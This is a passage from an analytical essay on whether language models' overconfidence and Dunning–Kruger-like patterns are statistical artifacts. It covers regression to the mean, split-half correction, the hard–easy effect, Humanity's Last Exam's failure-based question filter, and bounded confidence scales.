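Reliability also depends on how much the model's true accuracy varies across subjects. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, 25 questions per subject would give a reliability of 0.23 and a slope of −0.77. If the model were equally good at every subject, reliability would be zero, and the slope would be −1 even if the model's confidence matched its true accuracy perfectly. The artifact is therefore largest when researchers compare many similar subjects with few questions in each.

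The 9-point gap in the example assumes that the model's confidence matches its true average accuracy in each subject but doesn't vary with question difficulty. If confidence also tracks difficulty, the apparent gap shrinks. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 45% chance. Of the 84 units of variance due to luck, 25 come from drawing more or fewer hard questions, and the model's average confidence falls or rises to match. Only the other 59 still contribute to the apparent gap. The slope falls from −0.46 to −0.32, and the gap at 20 points below average falls from 9 points to about 6.

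It may seem odd that a calibrated model can look overconfident in its worst subjects. Calibration is a claim about answers or subjects grouped by confidence. Among all the subjects where this model states 59%, its average score is 59%. Grouping the same subjects by score instead collects the unlucky ones at the bottom. Grouping by confidence has a mirror-image weakness, since random variation in the confidences makes the most confident group look overconfident. (*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) groups answers by confidence, and reads the result as a Dunning–Kruger effect that is stronger in more advanced models.)

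### Ranking on one half, measuring on the other

Researchers can correct for luck by using different questions for ranking and for measuring. They split each subject's questions at random, rank the subjects by their scores on one half, and calculate the gap between confidence and score on the other half. Bad luck on the first half can then put a subject near the bottom without affecting its gap.

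The next table applies this to subjects that scored 20 points below average on 25 questions, with another 25 held back. It compares three models whose average gap is zero but whose confidence responds differently to their true accuracy.

| Rise in confidence per point of true accuracy | Gap on the questions used for ranking | Gap on the other 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +9.1 points | 0 |
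| 0.5 points | +14.6 points | +5.4 points |
| 0 | +20.0 points | +10.9 points |

Splitting removes about 9 points of false overconfidence in every row. The overconfidence that remains in the second and third rows is real, because the model is worse at these subjects than at others and its confidence hasn't fallen enough to match.

A real slope of this kind can arise without any special blindness in weak subjects. Across all subjects, the confidence of the model in the second row changes half as much as its accuracy, so it is overconfident where it is weak and underconfident where it is strong. Evidence of special blindness would have to go beyond the slope, for example by showing that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in weak subjects than their difficulty alone would explain. McIntosh and colleagues looked for this in people, using separate puzzles for ranking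 and for measuring. They still found the slope, but found no sign of the blindness. In the statistical model of misjudged rank that they selected by a procedure fixed in advance, performance contributed −0.68 to the relationship between skill and overestimation and the measures of insight contributed +0.14, so differences in insight slightly weakened the pattern. A simpler model with performance alone, which they added afterwards, did better still on their criterion for comparing models.

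They also kept all versions of a puzzle on the same side of the split. They began with 30 basic puzzles, set every third one aside for ranking, and only then made extra versions by changing the shapes. In a test for language models, questions about the same passage, or rewordings of one question, should likewise stay together. Otherwise, if a model happens to know the passage, that luck will raise its scores on both parts. Splitting doesn't help with faults that lower scores on both parts alike, such as many wrong answer keys in a subject.

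A split still understates how poorly confidence tracks accuracy. The 5.4-point gap in the table belongs to subjects that appear to be 20 points below average but are really 11 points below, so the slope appears to be −0.27 when it is really −0.5. Dividing −0.27 by the reliability, 0.54, gives the true slope. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, use this correction in the study of economics students that Dunning cited. They use students' earlier grades, a second measure of performance, as an instrumental variable. They divide the slope of the gap on earlier grades by the slope of the exam mark on earlier grades.

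Published claims about AI models therefore need two checks. The first is whether the scores are based on so few questions that luck could produce the slope. If luck can't explain the slope, the second is whether it shows anything more than confidence staying nearly the same as scores change.

### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* ranks six models by score, and also ranks 37 programming languages by score within each model. The models range from the small Mistral 7B and Phi-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The researchers built multiple-choice questions from CodeNet, a public collection of programming problems, to test whether models can write, understand and repair code and know a language's syntax. Each model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer, and the researchers call the average for each language "absolute confidence".

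They also measured relative confidence by showing a model two questions at a time, asking which one it was more confident of answering, and turning the choices into a rating for each question. They calculated the ratings with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses, using questions in place of players. They also used TrueSkill, a similar system.

Luck explains little of the paper's results. The test had 1,000 questions for each of 25 languages, and between 90 (Ceylon) and 987 (Visual Basic) for each of the other 12. If accuracy is near 70% and true differences between languages have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example, the average reliability is about 0.95. A model that knew its ability in each language perfectly would then show a slope of only −0.05. COBOL, one of the languages in which the paper reports the most overconfidence, had 1,000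 questions, so luck would typically move its score by no more than about 1.6 points.

The second check requires the slope of confidence on accuracy, which the paper does not report. Its tables give correlations instead, and these have several problems.

The text defines overconfidence as perceived performance minus actual performance, but the tables report correlations between actual performance and "AC − RC", which is absolute confidence minus relative confidence. This difference does not include accuracy, so a model could be badly overconfident on both measures and have a difference of zero.

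The correlation is also positive, with a Spearman coefficient (which compares two rankings) of 0.775 across languages. A Dunning–Kruger effect would produce a negative correlation, with overestimation falling as performance rises. The text beside the table is consistent with the positive sign. It describes overestimation as "higher for models and domains that are more high performing", the reverse of the claim in the abstract. Taken at face value, the result may only mean that absolute confidence rises more steeply with accuracy than relative confidence does, which would be a mildly good sign about the models' self-knowledge. The coefficient could support the abstract if the researchers had actually correlated accuracy with the gap and then dropped a minus sign, but nothing in the paper suggests that they did.

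The table gives the same three coefficients and p-values for models as for languages. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong if there were no real relationship.) The Spearman coefficient's p-value is 1.797 × 10⁻⁸, which is right for 37 languages but impossible for six models. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 2/720, or about 0.003. The coefficient is also impossible unless some of the models tie, because the nearest values that six models can produce are 0.771 and 0.829. Most likely someone copied the language results into the model rows. The same coefficients also appear as the baseline in a comparison with specially trained models, although the paper says that this comparison used only eight languages.

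This affects the paper's other findings, because they rely on the same measure. The researchers report a stronger effect in models they trained on a single programming language (a Spearman coefficient of 0.921) than in models trained on all eight (0.831). They also report an effect when they give a model different personas, reword the prompt, or sample its answers repeatedly. All of these coefficients are positive correlations between accuracy and the difference between two kinds of confidence, so none shows that overconfidence rises as ability falls.

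Rescaling creates a separate problem for relative confidence. The researchers rescaled each set of ratings so that the lowest-rated question had a confidence of 0 and the highest-rated had 1. But a model's choices between pairs of questions don't show how many questions it expects to get right. Suppose one model answers 95% of questions correctly and another answers 40%, and both sets of ratings are spread evenly around the middle. Both models then have a mean relative confidence of about 50%, so the strong one looks 45 points underconfident and the weak one 10 points overconfident, regardless of how many questions each expects to get right. The paper notes that the line for relative confidence crosses the line for actual performance in its comparison of models, and suggests that better models may become underconfident, but rescaling alone can produce that crossing.

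The claim about rare languages has a different problem. The paper reports a correlation of 0.797 between a language's position in GitHub's popularity ranking and the models' perceived performance, and concludes that rarity predicts overconfidence. But perceived performance measures only confidence, and showing overconfidence would require subtracting accuracy from it.

The remaining evidence is the graphs, which plot confidence and accuracy separately. According to the paper, they show overconfidence in COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and good calibration or underconfidence in Python and JavaScript. With this many questions the differences are probably real, so a model's confidence is likely to mislead a programmer who relies on it more in COBOL than in Python. But a model that states nearly the same confidence in every language would produce the same graph. According to the appendix, the effect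 is less apparent in Mistral and Phi-3, which perform badly and are overconfident in general. This seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that less competent models have a stronger bias.

The researchers list three possible explanations: the effect has the same cognitive cause in people and AI models, it has different cognitive causes, or it is "purely statistical". They say their results call for more work on the first two, but they run no test that could count against the third. They could run one with the data they already have. Splitting the questions in each language would remove what little luck there is, and the slope of absolute confidence on accuracy would show how far the models adjust their confidence in languages they know less well. Comparing AUROC across languages in which the model is about equally accurate would help show whether the models are also worse at recognising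 their mistakes in those languages.

### Four models with nearly the same confidence

Luck is an even poorer explanation for the results of Ghosh and Panday, who gave each of four models 6,000 questions. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy extend only about one percentage point either way. Across the four models, the slope of confidence on accuracy is −0.02, so the slope of the gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −1.02. Treating each combination of model and test separately gives 16 data points instead of four and a gap slope of −1.01. Both gap slopes are almost exactly the −1 expected if confidence were unrelated to ability.

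Ghosh and Panday's conclusion that better-performing models were progressively better calibrated holds only for the comparison between Kimi K2 and the rest. The other three models had accuracies of 70.9%, 75.4% and 80.9%, and gaps of 27.0, 10.6 and 18.6 points, so the best calibrated of the three was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the middle accuracy. The pattern therefore depends on Kimi K2, whose scores are doubtful. It scored implausibly low on HellaSwag and got only 3.9% on TriviaQA.

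Some of the confidence data also look wrong. Confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 with mean *m* can have a standard deviation of at most √(*m*(100 − *m*)), reached when every value is 0 or 100. Claude Haiku 4.5's mean was 86.0, so its limit is 34.7, but Ghosh and Panday report 41.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit is about 7, but they report 16.1. Either some recorded confidences were off the scale or the summary figures are wrong. This matters to their argument because they cite Haiku's large standard deviation as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question.

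If the flat confidence is genuine, a model's confidence may reflect how hard a question is in general, not how hard it is for that model. All models would then state similar confidences for the same questions, and the gap would have a slope of about −1 across models, even if each model adjusted well from easy subjects to hard ones. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports no signs that a model's confidence reflects an assessment of its own capability, though it cites earlier work in which models, after additional training, predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. The slope between models and the slope between subjects within one model can therefore have different causes, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

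### Verdicts counted as confidence

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect in fact-checking. The study gave nine models 5,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated true or false, in 47 languages. It measured a model's perceived ability as the share of claims on which the model gave a definite verdict, and its actual ability as its accuracy on those claims. Llama-2 7B, the smallest Llama model in the study, gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims and was right about 60% of the time. GPT-4o gave a verdict on fewer than 40% of claims but was right up to 89% of the time.

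Regression to the mean can explain very little of the pattern they found. Each accuracy they compared was based on at least 1,156 claims, and the pattern remained when they ranked the models by MMLU score. Ranking by MMLU serves the same purpose as splitting the questions, since a model's luck in fact-checking cannot affect its score on a different test.

The measure of perceived ability is the share of claims on which a model gives a verdict. That share is not an estimate of how often the model is right, so subtracting the model's accuracy from it doesn't give an overconfidence gap. Suppose a model knows the answer for 40% of the claims, has no idea about the rest, and gives a verdict only when it knows. All its verdicts would be right, and it would know its limits perfectly. But its perceived ability would be 40% and its actual ability 100%, so it would seem to underestimate itself by 60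 points. The annotators also counted any answer with a word such as "probably" or "possibly" as no verdict, so a model that correctly called a claim probably false got no credit for either confidence or accuracy.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, describes the finding as one about "expressed confidence". But Qazi and colleagues avoided asking the models to rate their confidence, because they considered such ratings unreliable.

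The results do support a narrower conclusion, that Llama-2 7B, the smaller model, was much more likely than GPT-4 to answer when it shouldn't have. This matters more to anyone using these models to check facts. On claims in Portuguese, Llama-2 7B gave a verdict 82% of the time and was right in 63% of those cases, so it gave a wrong verdict on about 30% of all claims. GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time and was right in 81% of those cases, so it gave a wrong verdict on about 5%.

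It is harder to say whether its size was the reason. The most accurate models all came from OpenAI, while the smaller ones were Llama and Mistral, so the difference could reflect how each company trained its models to handle doubtful claims. OpenAI's o1-preview also doesn't fit the pattern. It gave a verdict on 72% of claims and was right in 84% of those cases, so it was highly accurate without the reluctance to answer that Qazi and colleagues found in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

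## Hard tests and questions chosen because models fail them

The size and even the sign of an overconfidence gap depend on which questions a test contains. A model that looks overconfident on hard questions can look underconfident on easy ones. If test builders keep only questions that models have already got wrong, a calibrated model can look overconfident by 50 points or more. Humanity's Last Exam was built this way, and early models had calibration errors above 80 points on it.

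### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists often study confidence with two-option general-knowledge questions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. People choose an answer and state a confidence between 50%, a pure guess, and 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they got more right, a pattern called the hard–easy effect.

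The 1976 review warned that a few badly chosen questions can distort the result. For example, many people answer incorrectly when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If only 30% of people answer such a question correctly, nobody can be calibrated on it, because the lowest confidence on the scale is 50%.

The effect applies to people's estimates of their own scores and reverses when they compare themselves with others. According to *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their performance but wrongly believe they did better than others.

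### One set of judgements, two conclusions

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, tried to reconcile two seemingly contradictory lines of research. Studies of how people revise their opinions generally found judgements that were too cautious, while calibration studies generally found overconfidence. But the two groups of researchers sorted their data differently. The first averaged people's judgements of events with a known probability, while the second took all the judgements of, say, 80% and counted how many were right.

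Erev and his co-authors showed that random error alone can produce both results. Suppose a person answers 1,000 questions, with an 80% chance of getting each one right in one half and a 60% chance in the other. The person states the correct figure three quarters of the time, but otherwise mixes up the two kinds of question and states the wrong one.

| | Answers given 80% confidence | Answers given 60% confidence | Mean confidence |
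|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions with a true chance of 80% | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| 500 questions with a true chance of 60% | 125 | 375 | 65% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 65% | |

Of the answers given 80% confidence, only 75% are right, so a calibration researcher would report overconfidence. But the questions the person has a true 80% chance of getting right receive an average confidence of only 75%, so someone who sorts by true probability would report underconfidence. Over all 1,000 questions, mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the person has no overall bias.

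The same errors also produce a hard–easy effect. A test of only the 60% questions would show a gap of +5 points, and a test of only the 80% questions would show a gap of −5 points.

### Fair samples of questions

Another group of psychologists attributed apparent overconfidence to how the questions were chosen. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, a person may pick New York because its winters are colder. Cold winters are usually a good guide to latitude, but Rome is farther north. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so their quizzes contain more of these exceptions than the world does. A person who is well calibrated on ordinary questions will therefore look overconfident on these quizzes.

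The remedy is to define a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw questions from it at random. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies with two-option questions and compared the results of those that sampled this way with the results of those that did not.

| | Questions selected in other ways | Questions sampled at random |
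|---|---|---|
| Independent results | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence gap | +9 points | +1 point |
| Average gap, ignoring sign | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident on selected and randomly sampled questions, but did worse on the selected ones. Critics had argued that random samples were too easy to reveal overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky had found overconfidence in 1992 with questions about US states, where people got only about half the answers right on two of the three topics. Juslin and his co-authors therefore compared hard sets of both kinds, matched at an average accuracy of 65%. People were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random samples, so the way researchers chose their questions mattered even at equal difficulty, but it did not explain all of the overconfidence.

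Juslin and colleagues then measured how much of the hard–easy effect remained after removing known artifacts. In 17 question sets from their own laboratory, the gap fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Splitting the questions to remove the effect of luck reduced this to 0.42. Correcting instead for random error near the ends of the confidence scale reduced it to 0.41, and applying both corrections reduced it to 0.20. They concluded that the hard–easy effect had almost disappeared. But their 95% confidence interval for the corrected slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data fit a substantial effect about as well as no effect.

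Harvey (1997) argued that some overconfidence remained after fair sampling, and that defenders of the random-error account were using the word "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon. The later review supports Harvey on hard questions but finds very little overconfidence on typical random samples.

### Why one test cannot settle the sign

Random error and insensitivity to difficulty have the same effect on a test score. Both make confidence change less than accuracy from one test to another. Suppose that *C* = *k* + *bS*, where *S* and *C* are again accuracy and mean confidence, *b* is the slope and *k* is a constant. The gap is then

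*C* − *S* = *k* − (1 − *b*)*S*.

If *b* is below one, the gap is zero at *S* = *k* / (1 − *b*), positive on harder tests and negative on easier ones. The next table gives the results for a model with *b* = 0.4 and *k* = 45 points, for which the gap is zero at 75%.

| Accuracy on the test | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | −12 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | +15 points |
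| 10% | 49% | +39 points |

An evaluator who used the first test would call this model underconfident, and one who used the last would call it severely overconfident. Both would have measured correctly, but each result applies only to questions of that test's difficulty. Anyone who asks questions like those on the last test should discount the model's confidence heavily. To describe the model in general, an evaluator needs a mix of questions like the one the model's users ask, or results at several levels of difficulty from which to estimate *b* and *k*.

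In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle proves that the effect appears across tests if and only if this slope is below one. This condition is so easy to meet that we can infer little from the effect about the person who produced it. It will appear for a bored student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes and for a perfect judge who states the true chance of success on every question. Merkle calculates that random error in the stated confidences would need a variance of about 0.167 to hide the effect in a typical two-option experiment, while published estimates of that variance are between 0.015 and 0.03.

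Merkle's result concerns only the sign of the slope. Luck alone produces just a slight slope on long tests, so a steep slope across long tests of very different difficulty is still evidence that confidence responds too little to difficulty.

### Keeping only the failures

A hard test can be a fair sample of hard questions, but building a test from a model's own mistakes means selecting questions by the outcome the test is supposed to measure.

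Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, and a test builder keeps only those it gets wrong.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Wrong, and therefore kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 310 |

On the full set, mean confidence and accuracy are both 69%. The builder keeps only the 310 questions that the model got wrong, so accuracy on them is zero, while mean confidence is (50 × 90 + 120 × 60 + 140 × 30) / 310 = 51%. The same model now appears overconfident by 51 points.

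The model's score on the new test depends on why it made the original mistakes. It may have made them by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently from run to run. If each run is independent and the chance of a correct answer stays the same, the model will correctly answer 45 of the 50 questions where its confidence was 90%, 72 of the 120 at 60%, and 42 of the 140 at 30%. That is 159 out of 310, or 51%, which equals its mean confidence, so the false gap disappears.

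The model may instead have learned something false that it repeats every time. Its 90% confidence was still calibrated, since nine in ten of its answers at that level were right, but the filter kept only the wrong ones. On a second run it will get all 310 wrong again, so the false gap is the full 51 points. If half the mistakes at each level repeat and half are fresh draws, the gap is about 26 points.

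The filter can also create a false gap for a second model that was not used to select the questions. This happens if both models learned the same falsehoods from similar training data, but not if they make different mistakes.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) describes the exam. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with prizes of up to $5,000. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

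Human reviewers saw a question only if it passed a test against a group of models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without pictures. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, contributors could adjust the question, for instance by adding answer options. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, which reviewers cut to 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500.

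The organisers then gave the finished exam to models, including the four used to filter all the questions, and asked them to state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer.

| Model | Helped to filter the questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 points |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 points |
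| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 points |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 points |

The calibration error here is a root-mean-square error. Unlike ECE, it squares the differences between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root. This gives more weight to large differences, so the result is never smaller than ECE. Confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than 100 points in any group, so ECE is at least the square of the root-mean-square error when both are written as fractions. GPT-4o's error is so large that the two measures must be close, with its ECE between 0.79 (0.89²) and 0.89.

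The paper accepts that low scores are "partially by design" but draws a firm conclusion from the calibration errors, arguing that models with such low accuracy "should be calibrated, recognizing their uncertainty". Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), goes further and calls the combination of low accuracy and high calibration error strong evidence of confabulation.

A model should state lower confidence when a question is recognizably hard, and one that claims 90% confidence about the tendons of a hummingbird's tail deserves criticism. But the text of a question doesn't show that it passed a filter that removes questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 40% of specialist questions right and states 40% confidence on all of them. It is calibrated on the questions that specialists submit, but 40 points overconfident on those that remain after filtering. A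 model adjusted for the filter could state 5% on every question and look almost perfectly calibrated, without being any better at telling which of its answers were right.

The paper attributes the filter models' few correct answers to chance variation between runs. Many of them could be lucky guesses, since 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options. If the models' mistakes had mostly varied at random from run to run, calibrated models would have scored about as high as their confidence. The filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, so variation between runs did little to remove any false gap between confidence and accuracy.

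### How much error the filter could create

The number of attempts gives a rough ceiling on the false error. About 13,000 of 70,000 questions, or 18.6%, passed the filter. A model that was calibrated over all 70,000 and failed every question that passed would show the largest false error if it answered the rest correctly and stated the same confidence on every question. Its overall accuracy, and therefore its confidence, would be 81.4%. Because it got none of the questions that passed right, its error on them would be about 81 points.

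Varying the confidence from question to question can't raise this figure. If the model were certain and correct on half the questions, all its mistakes would fall in the other half, where its confidence would have to be 63%. The same upper limit applies to root-mean-square error.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had errors of 84 to 89 points, and o1 had 83. All four are above the ceiling, which suggests that these models were overconfident even before the filter. The margin is small, though, and depends on several assumptions:

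- The number of attempts was close to 70,000. The paper says "more than 70,000", and 81,000 would raise the ceiling to 84 points. It would take about 118,000 to reach GPT-4o's 89.
- Reviewers did not favour questions on which the models had been especially confident. Without this assumption, the relevant share is 2,500 out of 70,000, and the ceiling rises to 96 points.
- The answer key was right. A wrong key lets a question through the filter when the models answer it correctly and confidently, and some of the exam's keys have since needed correction.

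The ceiling also favours the models, because it requires each of them to have got 81% of all the submitted questions right. A model that got half of them right and always stated 50% confidence would show only 50 points of false error. The organisers could replace this estimate with a measurement by publishing the models' confidence and accuracy on all the submitted questions, including those the filter rejected.

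### Models that came later

The filter did not select questions based on the particular mistakes of DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. It can still affect these models, because questions that several earlier models got wrong are harder than they look.

Suppose a later model correctly answers 80% of the questions rejected from the exam but only 8% of those accepted, which makes its accuracy over all submissions 67%. If it can't tell the two groups apart and always states 67% confidence, it is calibrated on the submissions but 59 points overconfident on the exam. The upper limit is a model that gets every rejected question right. If it stated its accuracy over all submissions as its confidence on every question, its false overconfidence on the exam would be 81% of its failure rate there.

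For Claude 4 Sonnet this gives 75 points, equal to its published error, so selection could explain the whole error only if the model got every rejected question right. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it gives 64 points against a published 72. The gap suggests some real overconfidence but does not prove it, because a model whose confidence varies could have a somewhat higher root-mean-square error. For GPT-5 it gives 61 points against a published 50. Selection could explain GPT-5's entire error if the model got about 87% of the rejected questions right, which is plausible. Its result on this exam is therefore weak evidence of general overconfidence on specialist questions.

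Comparisons between later models are more informative. Scale AI's results, last updated in August 2025, include five models with accuracies between 17.8% and 20.3% and calibration errors of 34, 39, 57, 70 and 71 points. They answered the same questions about equally well, so difficulty can't explain why some had twice the error of others. Some models lowered their confidence on these questions much more than others, but it is less certain whether they did so by recognising hard questions or by learning what this exam is like, since developers have had access to the public questions.

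### Answers that researchers could not score

Selection can also happen after a model has answered. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident. They wrote 47 trap questions, designed to provoke common errors in counting, logic and spatial reasoning, and put them to two Llama models. The smaller, Llama-3.1-8B, answered under four instructions that ranged from no reasoning to exhaustive checking. Of 1,368 responses, some of them to ordinary questions, only 574 were trap answers they could score. The others included refusals, answers cut short, and answers that stated confidence in words such as "moderately confident".

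The researchers warn that uncertain answers may have been harder to score, which would inflate the overconfidence gap. Losing those answers would widen the gap only if the model was more overconfident on the remaining answers than on the lost ones. A calibrated model stays calibrated when answers are lost because of their stated confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 calibrated answers, dropping all 200 answers with 30% confidence raises both mean confidence and accuracy from 69% to 79%.

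Losing correct answers more often than wrong ones makes a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the researchers lose half of the correct answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, 400 correct and 150 wrong answers remain. Measured accuracy falls to 73%, 7 points below the model's confidence. This could happen if responses that spot a trap are longer and more often cut off.

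With this many missing answers, the possible error is large. When answering without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B got 46% of its scored answers right. Researchers could score 42% of responses across the study. If the same rate applied to Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on all its responses could be anywhere from 19% to 77%.

A more basic problem is that the study's main finding is inconsistent with its other figures. Hiremath and Hiremath report that ECE was worst with brief reasoning, at 10.4 points, and best with exhaustive reasoning, at 1.5. But they also report a 24.5-point gap between confidence and accuracy with exhaustive reasoning, and by their own formula ECE can't be smaller than the gap. The ECE figures must be wrong or describe different data. The gap fell from 49 points without reasoning to 24.5 with exhaustive reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only about 3.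 On these figures, more reasoning made the model less overconfident on trap questions.

Some evaluations assign a confidence to incomplete answers instead of dropping them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a second model extracted each answer and its confidence, and was told to enter 100 if no confidence was available. Suppose a model gets every question wrong, states 50% confidence on nine tenths of them and gives no confidence on the rest. Leaving out the incomplete answers gives a calibration error of 50 points, while entering 100 gives 57. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. This avoids that inflation but makes a model that refuses often look better calibrated than its actual answers are.

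## Confidence scales with limits and round numbers

A confidence report must fall between 0% and 100%, and language models mostly use a few round numbers near the top of the range. The limits push noisy reports towards the middle of the scale, and the narrow set of numbers makes confidence vary less than accuracy does. Researchers have interpreted both effects as signs of poor self-knowledge.

### Noise near the ends of the scale

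Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, and its reports scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 20 points. About 31% of those reports would fall below zero. If the model states 0% in those cases, the limit shortens the downward errors but leaves the upward ones alone, and the mean report rises to 14%. For a true chance *μ* near the bottom of the scale and noise *σ*, the mean report is

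*μ*Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *σ*φ(*μ*/*σ*),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a value. Here that gives 10 × 0.691 + 20 × 0.352 = 14.0. The same happens in reverse near 100%.

| True chance of success | Mean report with noise of 20 points | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | +8.0 points |
| 10% | 14.0% | +4.0 points |
| 20% | 21.7% | +1.7 points |
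| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 86.0% | −4.0 points |
| 100% | 92.0% | −8.0 points |

The size of the bias depends on what happens to the impossible reports. If the model discards them and draws again, the mean report for a true chance of 10% is 20%, not 14%. If the noise shrinks near the limit, so that the model reports 5% and 15% equally often, there is no bias. A noisy report has to be biased only when the true chance is exactly 0% or 100%.

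A lower limit can therefore add some false overconfidence on very hard tests, but not much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model with a 5% chance of success and 20 points of noise would report about 11% on average, which is about 6 points too high. The calibration errors in the exam's published results ran from 50 to 89 points. On most other tests, models' confidence is near the top of the scale, where noise makes them look less confident than they should be, so the upper limit is more likely to hide overconfidence than to create it.

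### Limits as an explanation of the Dunning–Kruger graph

The limits of a confidence scale raise low reports and lower high ones, the same pattern as in the Dunning–Kruger graph. Krajc and Ortmann noted in 2008 that students in the bottom quarter who misjudge their quarter can only place themselves too high. Magnus and Peresetsky turned this idea into a model and concluded that the whole effect is a statistical artifact.

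Magnus and Peresetsky used data from 665 students taking a statistics exam at an economics college in Moscow. Halfway through the exam, the students predicted their total grade out of 100, and anyone who came within three points earned a bonus point. The average prediction was 38.6 and the average grade was 39.8, so the students were not overconfident on average. The researchers then shifted each year's predictions so that their average matched that year's average grade.

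In the model, each student has a private prediction equal to the actual grade plus random noise. If it lies between 0 and 100, the student writes it down. If it lies outside that range, the student writes down a number a random distance inside the nearer limit, because in practice nobody predicts 0 or 100. The three quantities to estimate are the size of the noise, the typical distance from 0, and the typical distance from 100.

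Magnus and Peresetsky estimated the model's parameters in two ways. The first method finds the values that make the individual predictions most probable, and gave noise of 12.7 points. The second finds the values that bring the model's average prediction closest to a smoothed curve through the data, and gave noise of 29.6 points. They base their conclusion on the "near-perfect fit" from the second method. The next table shows the average predictions that each set of estimates implies.

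| Actual grade | Mean prediction with noise of 12.7 | Mean prediction with noise of 29.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| 20 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| 80 | 78.3 | 69.0 |

Noise of 29.6 points is far too large for these students. At the average grade of 40, it would give their errors a standard deviation of about 26 points, but the actual figure was 13. The curve fits the averages well only by assuming that individual students' errors varied twice as much as they did. With more realistic noise, the model follows the data for weak students but not for strong ones, which Magnus and Peresetsky attribute to the small number of high grades (only 14% were above 60). Regression to the mean is another likely reason. The students hadn't seen the second half of the exam when they made their predictions, so good luck on that half raised their grades but not their predictions.

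Even for weak students, the limit itself accounts for little of the rise in the average prediction. At a grade of 10 with the more realistic noise, cutting predictions off at zero would raise the average by only 1.6 points. The other 3.9 points come from assuming that students whose private prediction is below zero write down about 18 instead. That may be true, but it is an assumption about how weak students judge themselves, and the model was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

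The model fits the original experiments even less well. In the 1999 logic study, students at the 12th percentile placed themselves at the 62nd. Noise of 20 points and a limit at zero would explain about 3 points of that 50-point gap. More noise could not explain the whole gap, because symmetrical errors between fixed limits can never raise a below-average group's average self-rating above 50. Explaining the rest requires general optimism, or self-ratings that only loosely follow performance, as Krueger and Mueller argued.

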